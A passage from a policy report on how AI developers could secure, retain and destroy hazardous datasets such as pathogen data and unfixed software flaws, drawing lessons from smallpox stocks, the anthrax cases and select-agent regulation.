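Carelessness has exposed data too. In 2023 the security firm Wiz disclosed that AI researchers at Microsoft, while sharing training data, had accidentally published a link to a whole storage account containing 38 terabytes, including backups of two employees' computers. In 2025 Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database containing users' conversations open to the internet. The same year Business Insider found that Scale AI had kept confidential documents on projects for Meta, Google and xAI online, where anyone with the link could open them.

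These cases don't show how often hazardous data leaks, since someone who steals pathogen data would probably keep quiet.

### Dividing access

The CIA task force recommended separating the most sensitive tools, the knowledge about them and the people who work on them, and letting each person see only what their job requires. An AI developer could create an access group for each hazardous dataset and remove people from it when their work changes. If Anthropic divided 6,000 unreported flaws among thirty reviewers, for example, each would see only 200, and a thief among them would get about 3% of the list.

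Limiting access to a small group also helps investigators after something goes wrong. In 2002 the FBI's interest in Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same Army institute as Ivins, became widely known. The Department of Justice eventually cleared him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask, although he could have reached the same strain elsewhere in the institute. A company can't rule anyone out this way if everyone there can open the stolen file.

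Dividing access slows work because researchers learn from one another's data. The CIA center had loosened its security over the years because it valued creativity and collaboration. Developers can limit the slowdown by dividing access only to the hazardous datasets and leaving the rest open. AI agents that work with an employee's credentials need the same limits, since they can open whatever the employee can.

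An access group is useful only if its members can't add people to it on their own. Two-person approval, which Anthropic has used for access to model weights, would require a second employee to agree before anyone joined a group, exported data or changed the logging. It would have made Schulte's trick harder if the system had enforced the rule and no administrator could have overridden it. Requiring approval every time someone opens a file would be a mistake, because people who approve fifty requests a day stop reading them.

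### Logs and alarms

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend logs that record who opened or changed data, when and how, with cryptographic signatures to prevent tampering. A common method is for each entry to include a hash of the previous one. If a thief alters or deletes an entry, it no longer matches the hash in the next one, so the thief would have to rewrite every later entry to hide the change. The developer can catch this by sending the latest hash every few minutes to a separate system with different administrators.

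Logs cover only the systems connected to them. Bloomfield and colleagues note that every tool and storage system has to take part, and that institutions often resist the extra administration. Someone also has to review the logs. Software can help by flagging unusual behaviour, such as a large download in the week before someone leaves the company or access from an unexpected country. But the software will raise too many false alarms without a good record of normal behaviour, which nobody yet has for pathogen data. Engineers at AI companies routinely read huge files, so the hazardous data should be in a separate store where any bulk read stands out.

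Decoys produce fewer false alarms. A decoy is a fake record that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, so opening it triggers an alert. For biology, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest realistic data with a hidden impossibility, such as a protein that could not fold. A list of software flaws could include an invented flaw in a program running on the developer's own server, and an attempt to exploit it would show that someone had the list. But the developer has to keep decoys out of real work. A fake protein in a training set would make the model slightly worse, and a scientist who mistook it for a real one might waste weeks on it.

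### Limits on copying

The CIA center had no effective way to stop people from copying files to portable drives. Blocking these drives is simple, but staff can still send data over a network, so a provider may also limit how much data each user can transfer in a given period.

A limit on access to small datasets has to count documents, because most of these datasets would fit under a limit set in gigabytes. If each person could open 500 documents a day, which is more than anyone could read closely, one person would need about six months to copy the 91,000 documents in the earlier example of two filters. The same limit wouldn't protect the 52 laboratory protocols that OpenAI kept for a test, because one person could open them all in a day. A developer could let people read such material on screen but not download it, although they could still photograph the screen.

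A person checking labels can manage with 500 documents a day, but some work, such as training a classifier, requires the whole dataset. The developer has to run the programs for that work where the data is stored.

### Trusted research environments

A trusted research environment is a secure computing facility where approved users run their code on data they can't take away. They may export only results that have passed a check. OpenSAFELY, for example, already lets health researchers study the medical records of patients in England without downloading them. Operators usually organise the rules around the "Five Safes": safe people, projects, data, settings and outputs.

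For pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues would have users sign an agreement that limits them to approved projects. The machines would accept no connections from the internet, and users could install only approved software. The software rule would have helped against the LiteLLM attack. A facility that waited even a few days before installing new versions would never have received the poisoned ones, which were available for less than an hour. Human reviewers would check results for private information and for dangerous sequences or instructions. Researchers would not be allowed to export the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data.

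Testing a model on secret questions suits this arrangement well, because the model can be brought in and the only output is a score, which a reviewer can check quickly.

Training a filter is harder to fit into these controls. The resulting classifier may have many millions of parameters, and no reviewer can tell from them whether it has memorised hazardous text. At two bytes per parameter, a classifier with 100 million parameters takes up 200 megabytes, far more than 52 laboratory protocols would. But a filter that could never leave the facility would be of little use unless the developer also did its filtering there.

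A developer could copy its web crawl into a secure facility, filter it there, and let out only the cleaned text. Anyone who had both the original crawl and the cleaned version could compare them and find every page the filter had removed. The developer would have to guard the original crawl as well, or accept that employees with both versions can recover the removed pages. If the crawl is public, outsiders could also identify those pages using a leaked copy of the cleaned text.

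Cost is the other obstacle. The health facilities mostly run statistical analyses, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown such facilities can support large AI training runs, which would need special computing clusters or help from the big cloud companies. They want Congress to pay for a shared platform that small laboratories could use for a fee. Large AI developers already have the computing power and engineers, so their main costs for a separate hazardous-data cluster would be staff time and chips that sit idle between jobs.

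The facility's administrators could still read everything. Confidential computing would reduce that risk by processing data inside a protected part of the chip that they can't read. It needs special hardware, though, and Bloomfield and colleagues describe keeping data hidden throughout a research project as an unsolved problem.

### Approving transfers in advance

Laboratories sometimes have to transfer select agents to one another. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the government must approve a transfer in advance, and that approval expires after 30 days, or sooner if the facts supporting it change. The recipient must confirm delivery within two business days and report any package that is more than 48 hours late.

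The Federal Select Agent Program approved 231 transfers in 2024, less than one per working day, which is few enough for officials to look at each request. But approval depends on the sender describing the package correctly, and the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah spent years shipping live anthrax that it believed was dead.

An AI developer copies files too often for a regulator to approve every copy, so prior approval would make sense only when hazardous data leaves the company, for example to go to an outside tester. Someone outside the project team could check that the recipient has the right security and needs the whole dataset. The rule on late packages has no equivalent for data, because someone can copy a file in transit without delaying or damaging it. Encryption protects the file in transit, but not once the recipient has opened it. It is safer to let the recipient work in a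 trusted research environment on the developer's own systems, as with outside labelling firms.

### Controls for each data level

Bloomfield and colleagues assign these controls to their Biosecurity Data Levels. Each level from BDL-2 up includes the technical controls of the level below and adds more.

| Level | Who can use the data | Technical controls added |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anyone, with optional monitoring | None |
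| BDL-1 | Users with managed access | Logs, detection of unusual behaviour, download limits, risk scores, a record of each user's purpose |
| BDL-2 | Users with a verified identity | Hardware security keys, detection across institutions, watermarks |
| BDL-3 | Users with approval for a particular use | Trusted research environment, confidential computing, monitoring of typing and cursor movements, advanced decoys, real-time risk scores |
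| BDL-4 | Users who pass a screening beforehand | Recording of the data's origin and history inside the research environment, facial recognition, shared training of misuse detectors |

Some of these controls are ready to use, while others are closer to research. Hardware keys, which users must have in hand to log in, are cheap and familiar. A watermark hides an identifying pattern in the data so that officials can trace a leak, but it is hard to make one that survives editing, and a thief might plant a false one to blame somebody else. Recognising people by how they type takes months of observation for each user. Institutions can jointly train a misuse detector to learn from one another's incidents without pooling their data, but they must trust each other and use compatible systems. AI developers might find this especially difficult because they compete with one another.

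Risk scores, which software assigns to a job before it runs, could also delay legitimate work if they were often wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues treat the whole table as a first attempt that needs testing.

The table does not require two-person approval, even at BDL-4, although an administrator acting alone is the threat that Vault 7 best illustrates. Simple decoys would also be worth adding at BDL-2 for data that users can download, because they take little effort to set up.

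AI developers could grade the controls on their own data in the same way, starting with the cheapest. At the CIA, individual passwords, logs kept on a separate system, a block on portable drives and limits on access to old files would probably have stopped the theft or revealed it much sooner, and none of them needed new technology. Developers should apply these controls to every hazardous dataset that isn't already public, including the sorted part of a filtered-out corpus. Unfixed software flaws, unpublished pathogen measurements and the answer keys closest to real weapons work justify the expense of a trusted research environment. The flaws are harder to protect, because the developer has to send each one to a maintainer whose own computer may be much less secure.

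## Destroying data, keeping it, or declaring it harmless

A developer that deletes a hazardous dataset no longer has to guard it, log who opens it or count its copies. But deletion is hard to reverse, and the data may be useful later. Governments have debated the same trade-off since 1990 for the last known stocks of smallpox virus.

### The last smallpox stocks

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, two years after the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer who worked upstairs. Other laboratories agreed to destroy their stocks or hand them over, leaving stocks only at the CDC in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk.

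In 1990 a WHO committee advised destroying both smallpox collections by the end of 1993, once scientists had sequenced the DNA of representative strains, according to Chatham House's *Smallpox* (2011). The plan was to keep the information and destroy the virus. When the committee reconsidered in September 1994, all ten members still favoured destruction. According to Kreeger's *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists*, they thought the danger of biological warfare or an accidental outbreak outweighed the value of the research, much of which didn't need live virus. Scientists who wanted to keep the stocks pointed to hidden or forgotten samples elsewhere. Some also feared that thawing Siberian permafrost would expose the bodies of smallpox victims.

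The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, has since put off destruction repeatedly:

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Destroy the stocks in June 1999 |
| 1999 | Destroy them eventually, but keep them for research until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | Keep them "temporarily", with no end date |
| 2011 | Destroy them eventually, with the date still to be agreed |
| 2014 | Get advice on synthetic biology before deciding |
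| 2024 | Keep them, and review the decision by 2029 |

The World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) has most of the features of a sensible retention rule. It requires research to be time-limited and periodically reviewed, and calls for regular inspections and annual reports. But it postponed setting a new destruction date until the research results allowed countries to reach a consensus. The United States and Russia, which hold the virus, could therefore prevent its destruction by disagreeing.

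Edward Hammond of the Sunshine Project, which campaigned against biological weapons, argued in 2007 that WHO's own experts saw no need for the smallpox virus stocks in sequencing, diagnostic tests or vaccine development (summarised in Infection Control Today's *Should the U.S. and Russia Destroy Their Stocks of Smallpox Virus?*). Smithsonian Magazine's *Should We Destroy Our Last Living Samples of the Virus* reports that Gregory Poland, a vaccine researcher at the Mayo Clinic, saw no possible benefit in keeping the virus and so thought even a tiny risk of release was unacceptable.

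WHO's research committee saw more benefit. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), most members in 2018 thought scientists still needed live virus to develop antiviral drugs. Most saw no need for it in developing safer vaccines, beyond studies already approved, and members were divided on diagnostic tests. The first smallpox drug, tecovirimat, won US approval in 2018, and the committee wanted a second that worked differently. Supporters also credit the research with helping against mpox, a related disease. The benefit is real, but it is hard to say how much of it required the smallpox stocks, because the evidence that tecovirimat works came mainly from animals infected with related viruses.

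### The genome and horsepox

Scientists published complete smallpox genomes in the 1990s, as the committee had wanted. At the time a genome was only a record of the virus. By 2016 WHO's member states had accepted that someone could recreate the virus using public information and common laboratory procedures. That year the committee heard about the horsepox virus that researchers at the University of Alberta had built in about half a year, at a cost of about $100,000.

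Both sides found support in this. Inger Damon of the CDC and two colleagues had already argued in 2014 that because scientists could recreate smallpox, the world needed more vaccine research before destroying the virus, as the journalist Grant reported. But if scientists can recreate the virus, they could also destroy the stocks now and make more in an emergency. Destroying the stocks would harm research less than opponents feared and improve safety less than supporters hoped. It would still remove the only known places from which someone could steal live virus without building it.

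WHO responded with limits on physical DNA, though anyone can still download the whole smallpox genome sequence as a file. Only the two repositories may hold more than 20% of the genome as DNA, and nobody may try to make live virus from it. Countries have to write these recommendations into their own rules.

A developer that deletes a filtered-out corpus but keeps the web crawl and the filter can easily produce the same documents again. Deletion would still prevent a thief or careless employee from leaking a collection that is already sorted.

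Laboratory protocols that a developer commissioned from experts cannot be regenerated from the web. Deleting them therefore removes more danger than deleting web data, but the developer also loses more. As a result, developers are often most reluctant to delete the datasets most worth deleting.

Postponing the destruction of smallpox stocks keeps the option of destroying them later, but a theft or accident in the meantime could be just as irreversible as destruction. In September 2019 a gas explosion started a fire at VECTOR, one of the two repositories. The centre said that no biological material was in the room, and there is no known case of smallpox virus escaping from either repository since 1980. WHO inspects both sites, and its committee reviews each project. As far as the public record shows, AI developers keep hazardous data without such inspections or reviews.

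### The Iowa State collection

Iowa State University took about two days to decide to destroy its anthrax collection. In October 2001, reporters linked the anthrax that had killed a man in Florida to the "Ames strain", and the university is in Ames, Iowa. Its veterinary college had more than 100 vials, the oldest from 1928. University officials consulted the FBI and the CDC, and neither objected to destroying them. According to Iowa State Daily's *Ames anthrax famous, but strain from other state* (2002), the officials also considered the vials' value for teaching, but guards would have cost $30,000 a month. Staff steamed the vials overnight in an autoclave and then burned them.

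*Experts See F.B.I. Missteps Hampering Anthrax Inquiry*, by Broad, Johnston and colleagues, reports that scientists thought an exact match between the bacteria in the letters and a vial in the destroyed collection might have shown when someone first isolated the strain and how widely laboratories had shared it. The FBI's Miami office had advised that the strain was too common to be useful as evidence. Many labels were cryptic and the records were poor, so the university didn't know exactly how many strains it had destroyed. James Roth, the microbiologist in charge, said "now we'll never know" whether they would have helped. News reports disagreed on the size of the collection, which CNN's *Iowa Lab Destroyed Its Anthrax Sample* (2001) described as a single sample.

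The loss was probably small. In January 2002 the *Washington Post* reported that the Ames strain came from Texas. The Army had named it after Ames because a shipping container had the address of a federal laboratory there. None of the university's vials had that name on the label, and Roth said none of the strains was highly virulent. But the *Post*'s report came three months after the university burned the collection. University officials had asked sensible questions, but they were still guessing when they burned it, and the guess turned out to be right.

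The FBI made a more serious mistake with its own evidence when it threw away a sample that Bruce Ivins submitted in February 2002. The sample came from the flask that investigators later linked to the anthrax letters, but the FBI rejected it because it was in the wrong kind of tube. The tests that later made it valuable didn't exist yet. In late 2006 the FBI retrieved a duplicate from Northern Arizona University, and tests found all four of the genetic markers that scientists had identified in the letters, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). The later sample that Ivins submitted from the same flask had shown none of them. An FBI official, Vahid Majidi, told reporters that "obviously we would do things differently today", according to the Washington Examiner's *FBI had, then tossed, anthrax type used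 in attacks*.

If someone used AI to help carry out an attack, investigators would want to know whether the attacker's material had come from a developer's files. A developer that had deleted the text could still answer part of that question by comparing the attacker's files with keyed hashes and MinHash values kept from its inventory. Data that may already be connected to an incident should be exempt from any deletion rule, and a court or the police could hold a sealed copy.

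Iowa State also needed more time. Its officials got answers within a day or two from people at the FBI who may not have understood what the collection contained. A developer could give 30 days' notice of each planned deletion to its own lawyers and security team, and to a government contact for the most hazardous data. The files would stay encrypted in the meantime.

### Making a pathogen harmless but useful

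Laboratories often want to inactivate a pathogen, which means killing it while preserving the physical features that researchers need. Dead anthrax spores, for example, are useful for testing detectors and developing vaccines. Sterilising waste, by contrast, only has to make it safe to throw away. The select agent rules exclude dead organisms, so a laboratory can send inactivated ones to unregistered laboratories.

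The Army's Dugway Proving Ground made dead anthrax in bulk for other laboratories. Staff treated the spores with gamma radiation, then tested part of each batch under conditions where living spores would grow. If nothing grew, they issued what they called a death certificate. On 22 May 2015 a private company told the CDC that it had found live spores in one of Dugway's shipments.

Dugway certified 86 batches of anthrax as dead between 2004 and 2015, according to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015). It still had 33 of them, and a new CDC test found live spores in 17. Samples from those 17 had gone to 194 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) counts 575 shipments. The Army said the concentrations were low and the public had not been at risk.

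Many of the recipients hadn't dealt with Dugway directly. Of the 183 laboratories known by July 2015 to have received samples, Dugway had supplied 86, and those had passed samples on to the other 97, according to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*. Nobody had much reason to track samples that had been certified as dead.

A Pentagon review found that the main failure was in the tests. Dugway tested only 5% of each batch, the smallest share among the four military laboratories that handled anthrax, and began testing very soon after irradiating the spores. Damaged spores can take longer to start growing, so an early test may miss them.

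The small sample was a weakness even if the test worked perfectly. Suppose a batch contains 10 live spores, spread at random, and staff test 5% of it. The chance that all 10 are in the untested part is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The batch would need about 59 live spores for the test to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Staff could be certain only by testing the whole batch, which would use it up and leave nothing to ship.

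The Army's investigators, who reported that December, declined to name a single cause. They noted that spores might repair themselves after radiation, which nobody had studied properly, and that even the new CDC test might have missed live spores at the time. They also found evidence that some staff had carelessly prepared or manipulated death certificates, and that managers had played down earlier accidents. Inspectors came every two or three years and reviewed written procedures and the condition of the building, but not how the laboratory killed its spores. Hassell (2015) told Congress that the military laboratories had no standard procedures, possibly because they reported to different commands.

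GAO concluded in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) that nobody knew how often other laboratories had made this mistake. The Federal Select Agent Program had counted 10 cases of incomplete inactivation from 2003 through 2015, and GAO identified another 11. Staff couldn't easily find the cases because the programme's reporting forms had no question about whether a failed inactivation was involved. The government also had no consistent definition of inactivation and gave researchers little guidance on proving that a method worked.

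The rules are now stricter. *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005, amended 2017), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a laboratory to use a method that tests have shown to work and then confirm the result with a viability test. A method that worked on one strain must also be proved on any strains that are harder to kill. The lead scientist signs a certificate, and the laboratory records who did the work and investigates any failure. Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, a laboratory must validate the method itself if it plans to keep the material for use, but it can rely on established methods for waste.

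### Redacted datasets, summaries and embeddings

An AI developer may want to do something similar with its hazardous data. It could remove the most dangerous passages, summarise the documents or convert them into embeddings, and then declare the result safe. Access limits would no longer apply, and staff could share the data with contractors and researchers. If the declaration was wrong, hazardous data would spread as the spores did.

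Redaction fails if a reader can work out what is missing. A person might need expert knowledge to do this, but a capable language model may be able to infer the missing text from what surrounds it. A developer can test for this by asking a strong model to restore the missing passages and comparing its answers with the originals. The developer can also fine-tune a model trained on filtered data on the redacted documents, and check whether its score on hazardous questions rises more than it would after training on ordinary biology.

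A summary may be more dangerous than the original, because it can pick out the one useful finding in a 20-page paper that is mostly background. A summary inherits the hazard tier of its source, and a reviewer should read the summary before lowering that tier.

Embeddings are less safe than they look, because short passages of text can often be recovered from the numbers. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that guesses a text, computes the guess's embedding, compares it with the target embedding and corrects the guess over many rounds. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages, about two dozen words each, exactly. Longer passages are harder to recover, and the method requires access to the program that made the embeddings. But a thief who took a developer's search database might well get both the embeddings and that program.

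Reading a file doesn't use it up, as testing spores does, so a developer can check every document instead of 5% of them. The harder problem is that a model released two years later may easily restore a redacted file that no current model can, much as damaged spores may recover. A declaration of safety should therefore name the test, the model used and the date, and should expire. The developer also needs a list of everyone who received the data, including those who got it second-hand, so that it can warn them if the data fails a later test.

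The rule on tougher strains also applies well to redaction. A redaction method that works on general microbiology may fail on documents about pandemic viruses, where a strong model may need fewer clues to recover what was removed. The developer should therefore test the method on the most hazardous kind of document it will be used on. If a company doesn't want to pay for these tests, it can treat the redacted version like the original or delete both. Success is easier to define for deletion, though deletion isn't as simple as it looks.

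### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting a file usually removes only the entry that tells the computer where the data is, and the data stays on the drive until something overwrites it. Large storage systems also keep several copies on different machines, and many save earlier versions in case someone makes a mistake. Backups can keep a copy for years.

A developer can encrypt each dataset with its own key from the day it creates the data, and destroy the key when the dataset expires. Every encrypted copy then becomes unreadable, including those in backups that staff can't alter. The National Institute of Standards and Technology accepts this method, called cryptographic erasure, under certain conditions. It fails if a copy of the key survives, and it doesn't affect unencrypted copies saved elsewhere. It works best in a secure facility where people can't take data out.

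A contractor's copies are harder to erase, because destroying the encryption key doesn't affect files the contractor has already decrypted and saved. The developer can require the contractor to sign a statement listing the systems it searched, which would at least make a false claim of deletion easier to punish.

Deleting a hazardous dataset leaves open what to do with the models trained on it. The US Federal Trade Commission has sometimes required companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, agreed to delete face-recognition models that it had built with users' photos without proper consent. A rule on hazardous data could treat models according to their purpose. OpenAI used a hazardous training mixture to tune versions of gpt-oss for biology and hacking, so deleting the mixture while keeping the weights would achieve little. A filter trained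 on hazardous examples protects other models, so the developer should keep it, under guard, after deleting most of the examples. Trying to erase knowledge from a finished model is a poor substitute for deleting the model, because attackers can often undo the erasure easily.

Nobody can prove that every copy of a file is gone. WHO's practice of having witnesses watch smallpox material being destroyed comes as close as is practical. In January 2014 South Africa destroyed its fragments of smallpox DNA in front of WHO biosafety staff, a member of the research committee and other witnesses. WHO used the same procedure later that year for forgotten vials found in Bethesda, after scientists had sequenced the virus in them. The witnesses could confirm that those vials were destroyed, but they couldn't rule out others elsewhere.

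Select agent laboratories face the same limit. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, 105 of them left the programme between 2015 and 2024. Each had to prove that it had destroyed or transferred its agents, but that proof was only as reliable as the laboratory's inventory.

To show that it has destroyed a dataset, a developer could have two employees and an outside witness watch the destruction of the dataset's encryption key, and log the event. It could then scan its systems for leftover copies. The resulting certificate should state which systems the scan covered and on what date, because no one could be certain that every copy is gone.

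### When the law requires a company to keep data

In May 2025 Ona Wang, a US magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and had argued that deleted conversations could contain evidence. The order covered most consumer accounts and many business users of the API, but not the enterprise and education versions of ChatGPT or customers with a zero-retention agreement.

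OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises, but a district judge upheld it in June. The company said it had put the logs in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. The duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep those it had already saved. In November Wang ordered the company to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

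The order concerned copyright, but it also covered any conversations about weapons in the same logs. A deletion rule for hazardous data would have to yield to orders like this one. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring courts to consider whether a sample would be enough, and by requiring companies to store the preserved data separately and stop using it for anything else. Companies should also have to delete the data within a fixed period after the order ends, since people may forget about it once the lawsuit is over.

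A second dispute in the same litigation concerns data that OpenAI did delete. OpenAI had trained early GPT models on two collections of books, Books1 and Books2, which authors allege came from a pirate library. It deleted both in 2022, before the authors sued, and at first gave "non-use" as its reason. It later claimed that its reasons were confidential legal advice. In November 2025 Wang ruled that the company couldn't give a reason and also claim that its reasons were confidential, and ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion. OpenAI said it would appeal.

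A good retention rule would require deleting a dataset that nobody uses. OpenAI apparently had no routine schedule to point to, so the plaintiffs could suggest that it was hiding evidence. Under US federal court rules, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information once it expects a lawsuit, and a judge can impose the harshest penalties if the party destroyed the information to keep it from the other side. A company that deletes on a published schedule and records its reason each time can more easily show that it had no such purpose. The company's lawyers should check for lawsuits and investigations before each deletion, and their advice can stay confidential if the stated reason is in a separate record.

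### A retention rule

A retention rule would make the purpose and expiry date in a developer's inventory binding. At each review, the developer would delete the dataset unless someone made a case for keeping it. The smallpox decisions had the opposite default, and the virus was kept whenever countries failed to agree. The periods below are only suggestions.

| Dataset | Purpose that justifies keeping it | Review | What stays after deletion |
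|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered-out corpus | Comparing new filters with old ones | 6 months after filtering | A small labelled sample, keyed hashes |
| Labelled examples | Training and testing the filter | Every year | The filter and its test results |
| Answer keys and expert protocols | Comparing models | Every year, and when models score near the maximum | Scores |
| Worst-case mixture and tuned model | Checking the decision to release a model | 1 year after release | The published results |
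| Unfixed software flaws | Getting them fixed | Each flaw separately | A hash and the date of the fix |

The corpus of 1.09 million documents from the earlier example shows how this would work. Its owner registers it as material for testing the biology filter and sets a review for six months later. By then the team has used only its sample of 20,000 removed documents, of which about 1,600 are hazardous. The owner asks to keep the sample for another year and gives up the rest. During a 30-day notice period, the lawyers find no court order or investigation that covers the data. Two employees then destroy the key, and a program searches for leftover copies.

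The team must also delete the table of filter scores, because anyone with the web crawl could use it to select the same documents again. If the team later needs the whole corpus, it can rerun the filter on the company's own crawl, which would still have the pages even if some had vanished from the web. Undoing a mistaken deletion would therefore take some computing time.

Deleting commissioned protocols by mistake would be more expensive, since the developer would have to hire experts again. The rule should make it easy to renew permission to keep protocols that are part of a test in use. At the first review, OpenAI would have to delete the protocols it collected for TroubleshootingBench but left out of the final test, unless it had a new purpose for them.

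Researchers could defeat the rule by renewing everything just in case. The smallpox stocks have survived more than thirty years of reviews, partly because the people who wanted to use the virus could always name another project. A developer could require someone outside the team to approve each renewal and refuse a second one if nobody had used the data since the first. Strict deletion might also lead people to hide private copies. A quick way to retrieve a sample for a new project would reduce the temptation, and scans would find some of the copies.

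Records of software flaws need a different default. Deleting the record of an unfixed flaw doesn't fix the software, and an attacker's model may find the same flaw. When the review date arrives, the developer should report the flaw to the maintainer if it hasn't already, and delete the details only after a fix is available. It should delete any working attack code first, because the maintainer no longer needs it and attackers could still use it against people who haven't updated. A developer with a public ledger like Anthropic's has to keep the written report until publication.

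By early November 2026 Anthropic had at least 26,000 candidate software flaws that no outside firm had reviewed and that it had not yet reported to anyone. Many are probably duplicates or mistakes, and sending them all at once would overwhelm maintainers. Anthropic could keep only the name of the software and the part of the code involved, delete the instructions for reproducing each flaw, and have a model work them out again when a reviewer is free. A thief would then get a list of places to look instead of thousands of ready-made reports. This would protect less as models improved, because a thief with a good enough model could also work out the instructions.

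## Reporting, inspection, penalties and their cost

A deletion deadline has little effect if nobody notices when a developer ignores it. The Federal Select Agent Program, which oversees dangerous pathogens, relies on laboratories to report their own accidents and sends inspectors to look for those that go unreported. Its record since 2003 shows how often it punishes anyone, what it has missed and how much it burdens researchers.

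### How the select agent programme enforces its rules

The Code of Federal Regulations requires a laboratory to notify the Federal Select Agent Program immediately when it discovers the theft, loss or release of a select agent. A release is an escape from the equipment that contains the agent, or an accident that exposes a worker. For a theft or loss, the laboratory first calls or emails with the name of the agent, the room, an estimate of how much is missing and since when, and a list of the police forces it has contacted. It must submit a full form within seven days. According to the programme's *APHIS CDC Form 3 Guidance Document*, the laboratory uses the form to report whether it told the FBI, whether it found the material and how long the material was missing. The laboratory must report even if it has already recovered everything.

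Inspectors can arrive without warning and copy any relevant record. They normally visit before a laboratory registers, when it renews every three years, and at least once between renewals. In 2017 the programme decided to make all the in-between visits unannounced. According to GAO, a simple laboratory may need one inspector for a day, and a large one up to ten inspectors for a couple of weeks. Laboratories must also inspect themselves every year and give staff the numbers of government hotlines that take anonymous reports.

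A laboratory with serious problems can volunteer for a corrective action plan, which sets a deadline for fixing each problem, and the programme monitors its progress. If it declines, it has 30 days to fix everything or risk losing its registration. The programme can suspend all or part of a registration, or revoke it. The laboratory must then stop the affected work at once, secure its stocks and follow the government's instructions for disposing of them. It can appeal within 30 days, but the appeal goes to the secretary of the department that made the decision.

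The programme refers cases to investigators in the health and agriculture departments because it can't issue fines itself. In 2017 those investigators could fine a laboratory up to $500,000 and an individual up to $250,000 for each violation. The programme reports possible crimes to the FBI, and a conviction can bring up to five years in prison.

### The results for 2024 and 2025

In 2024 the programme used the stronger of these powers very little, according to the Federal Select Agent Program:

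| Event or action in 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Inspections | 196 |
| Reports of releases | 273 |
| Reports of losses | 9 |
| Reports of thefts | 0 |
| Notifications to the FBI | 14 |
| New corrective action plans | 1 |
| Referrals for possible fines | 1 |
| Suspensions or revocations | 0 |

None of the 273 releases made anyone ill. Registered laboratories reported only 83 of them. The other 190 reports came from places such as hospital laboratories, where staff typically handle a patient's sample before they know what is in it. Of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment, 876 worked at unregistered laboratories. Most of the FBI notifications concerned the record-keeping losses and the discoveries of unlisted material. The rest involved a trespasser who never reached the registered area, a former employee connected with a loss, and a suspected phishing email.

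The programme should send the laboratory a report within 30 business days of each inspection. In 2025 it issued 164 of these reports, 88% of them on time, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. Of the 20 late reports, 19 followed a lapse in government funding that limited the programme's work for 43 days that autumn, and the other was one day late. Every report was on time in the previous three years. The record was much worse in 2016, when CDC missed the target for 27% of its reports and took 224 business days to issue one of them.

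These figures measure how quickly inspectors write, and they are of little use for judging what inspectors find. The number of findings that needed urgent action is more informative, and inspectors issued only two in 2025.

### Good compliance or soft enforcement

The programme interprets the 2024 figures as showing that most laboratories comply, and there is decent evidence for this. It knows of no deaths among laboratory workers, and no illness among the public, from work with select agents in regulated laboratories since 2003. Fewer than one in a hundred people with approved access needed medical attention after a release in 2024. Inspectors made nearly as many visits as there are registered laboratories, so a lack of inspections doesn't explain the lack of suspensions.

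The same figures would also fit a regulator reluctant to punish. GAO found that the programme suspended or revoked only ten registrations from 2003 through 2016, and that one of the ten belonged to a federal laboratory. That is roughly in line with the federal share of registered entities, which is about 13%. But no federal laboratory had ever paid a fine. The health department's inspector general had decided not to fine them because the money would only move from one part of the government to another, and because it considered corrective plans more effective.

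The annual report can't settle the question, because it counts inspections and sanctions but not the violations that inspectors found. For security reasons, the programme also keeps secret which laboratories broke which rules. Hotline reports can't settle it either. There have been no more than five in any year since 2015, which could mean that staff have little to complain about or that they don't trust the hotline.

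The best evidence comes from cases that outsiders uncovered, because these show what the programme's methods missed. They suggest that laboratories comply well with rules an inspector can check on the spot, such as locks and lists of names, but that the programme is much weaker at finding accidents that laboratories hide.

### Texas A&M

In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis after cleaning a chamber used for experiments with airborne *Brucella* bacteria. Doctors diagnosed the illness that April. The university should have reported it immediately, but it didn't tell the CDC until April 2007, after campaigners at the Sunshine Project had requested its records under the state's public-records law. The group then found that the university had also failed to report blood tests showing signs of exposure to the Q fever bacterium in three other workers. Routine inspections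 had not uncovered any of these cases.

CDC suspended all of the university's select agent work in mid-2007. Its investigators then found more violations, including missing vials and people working with agents without approval. In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million, the programme's largest penalty up to then.

The punishment was substantial, but the discovery depended on a campaigner using a public-records law, which applies to public bodies and not to companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic. If an AI company failed to report the theft of a hazardous dataset, the government would most likely learn of it because an employee spoke up or the thief posted the files.

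### CDC's own laboratories

In June 2014 staff at a CDC laboratory tried to kill anthrax bacteria with a chemical treatment and then sent the material to colleagues in laboratories with less protection. A test plate had shown no growth after a day, but about a week later someone noticed that bacteria had grown on it. More than 80 staff may have been exposed, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Concerns over Federal Select Agent Program Oversight of Dangerous Pathogens* (2018), and none became ill. The agriculture department's inspectors investigated so that CDC would not be investigating itself.

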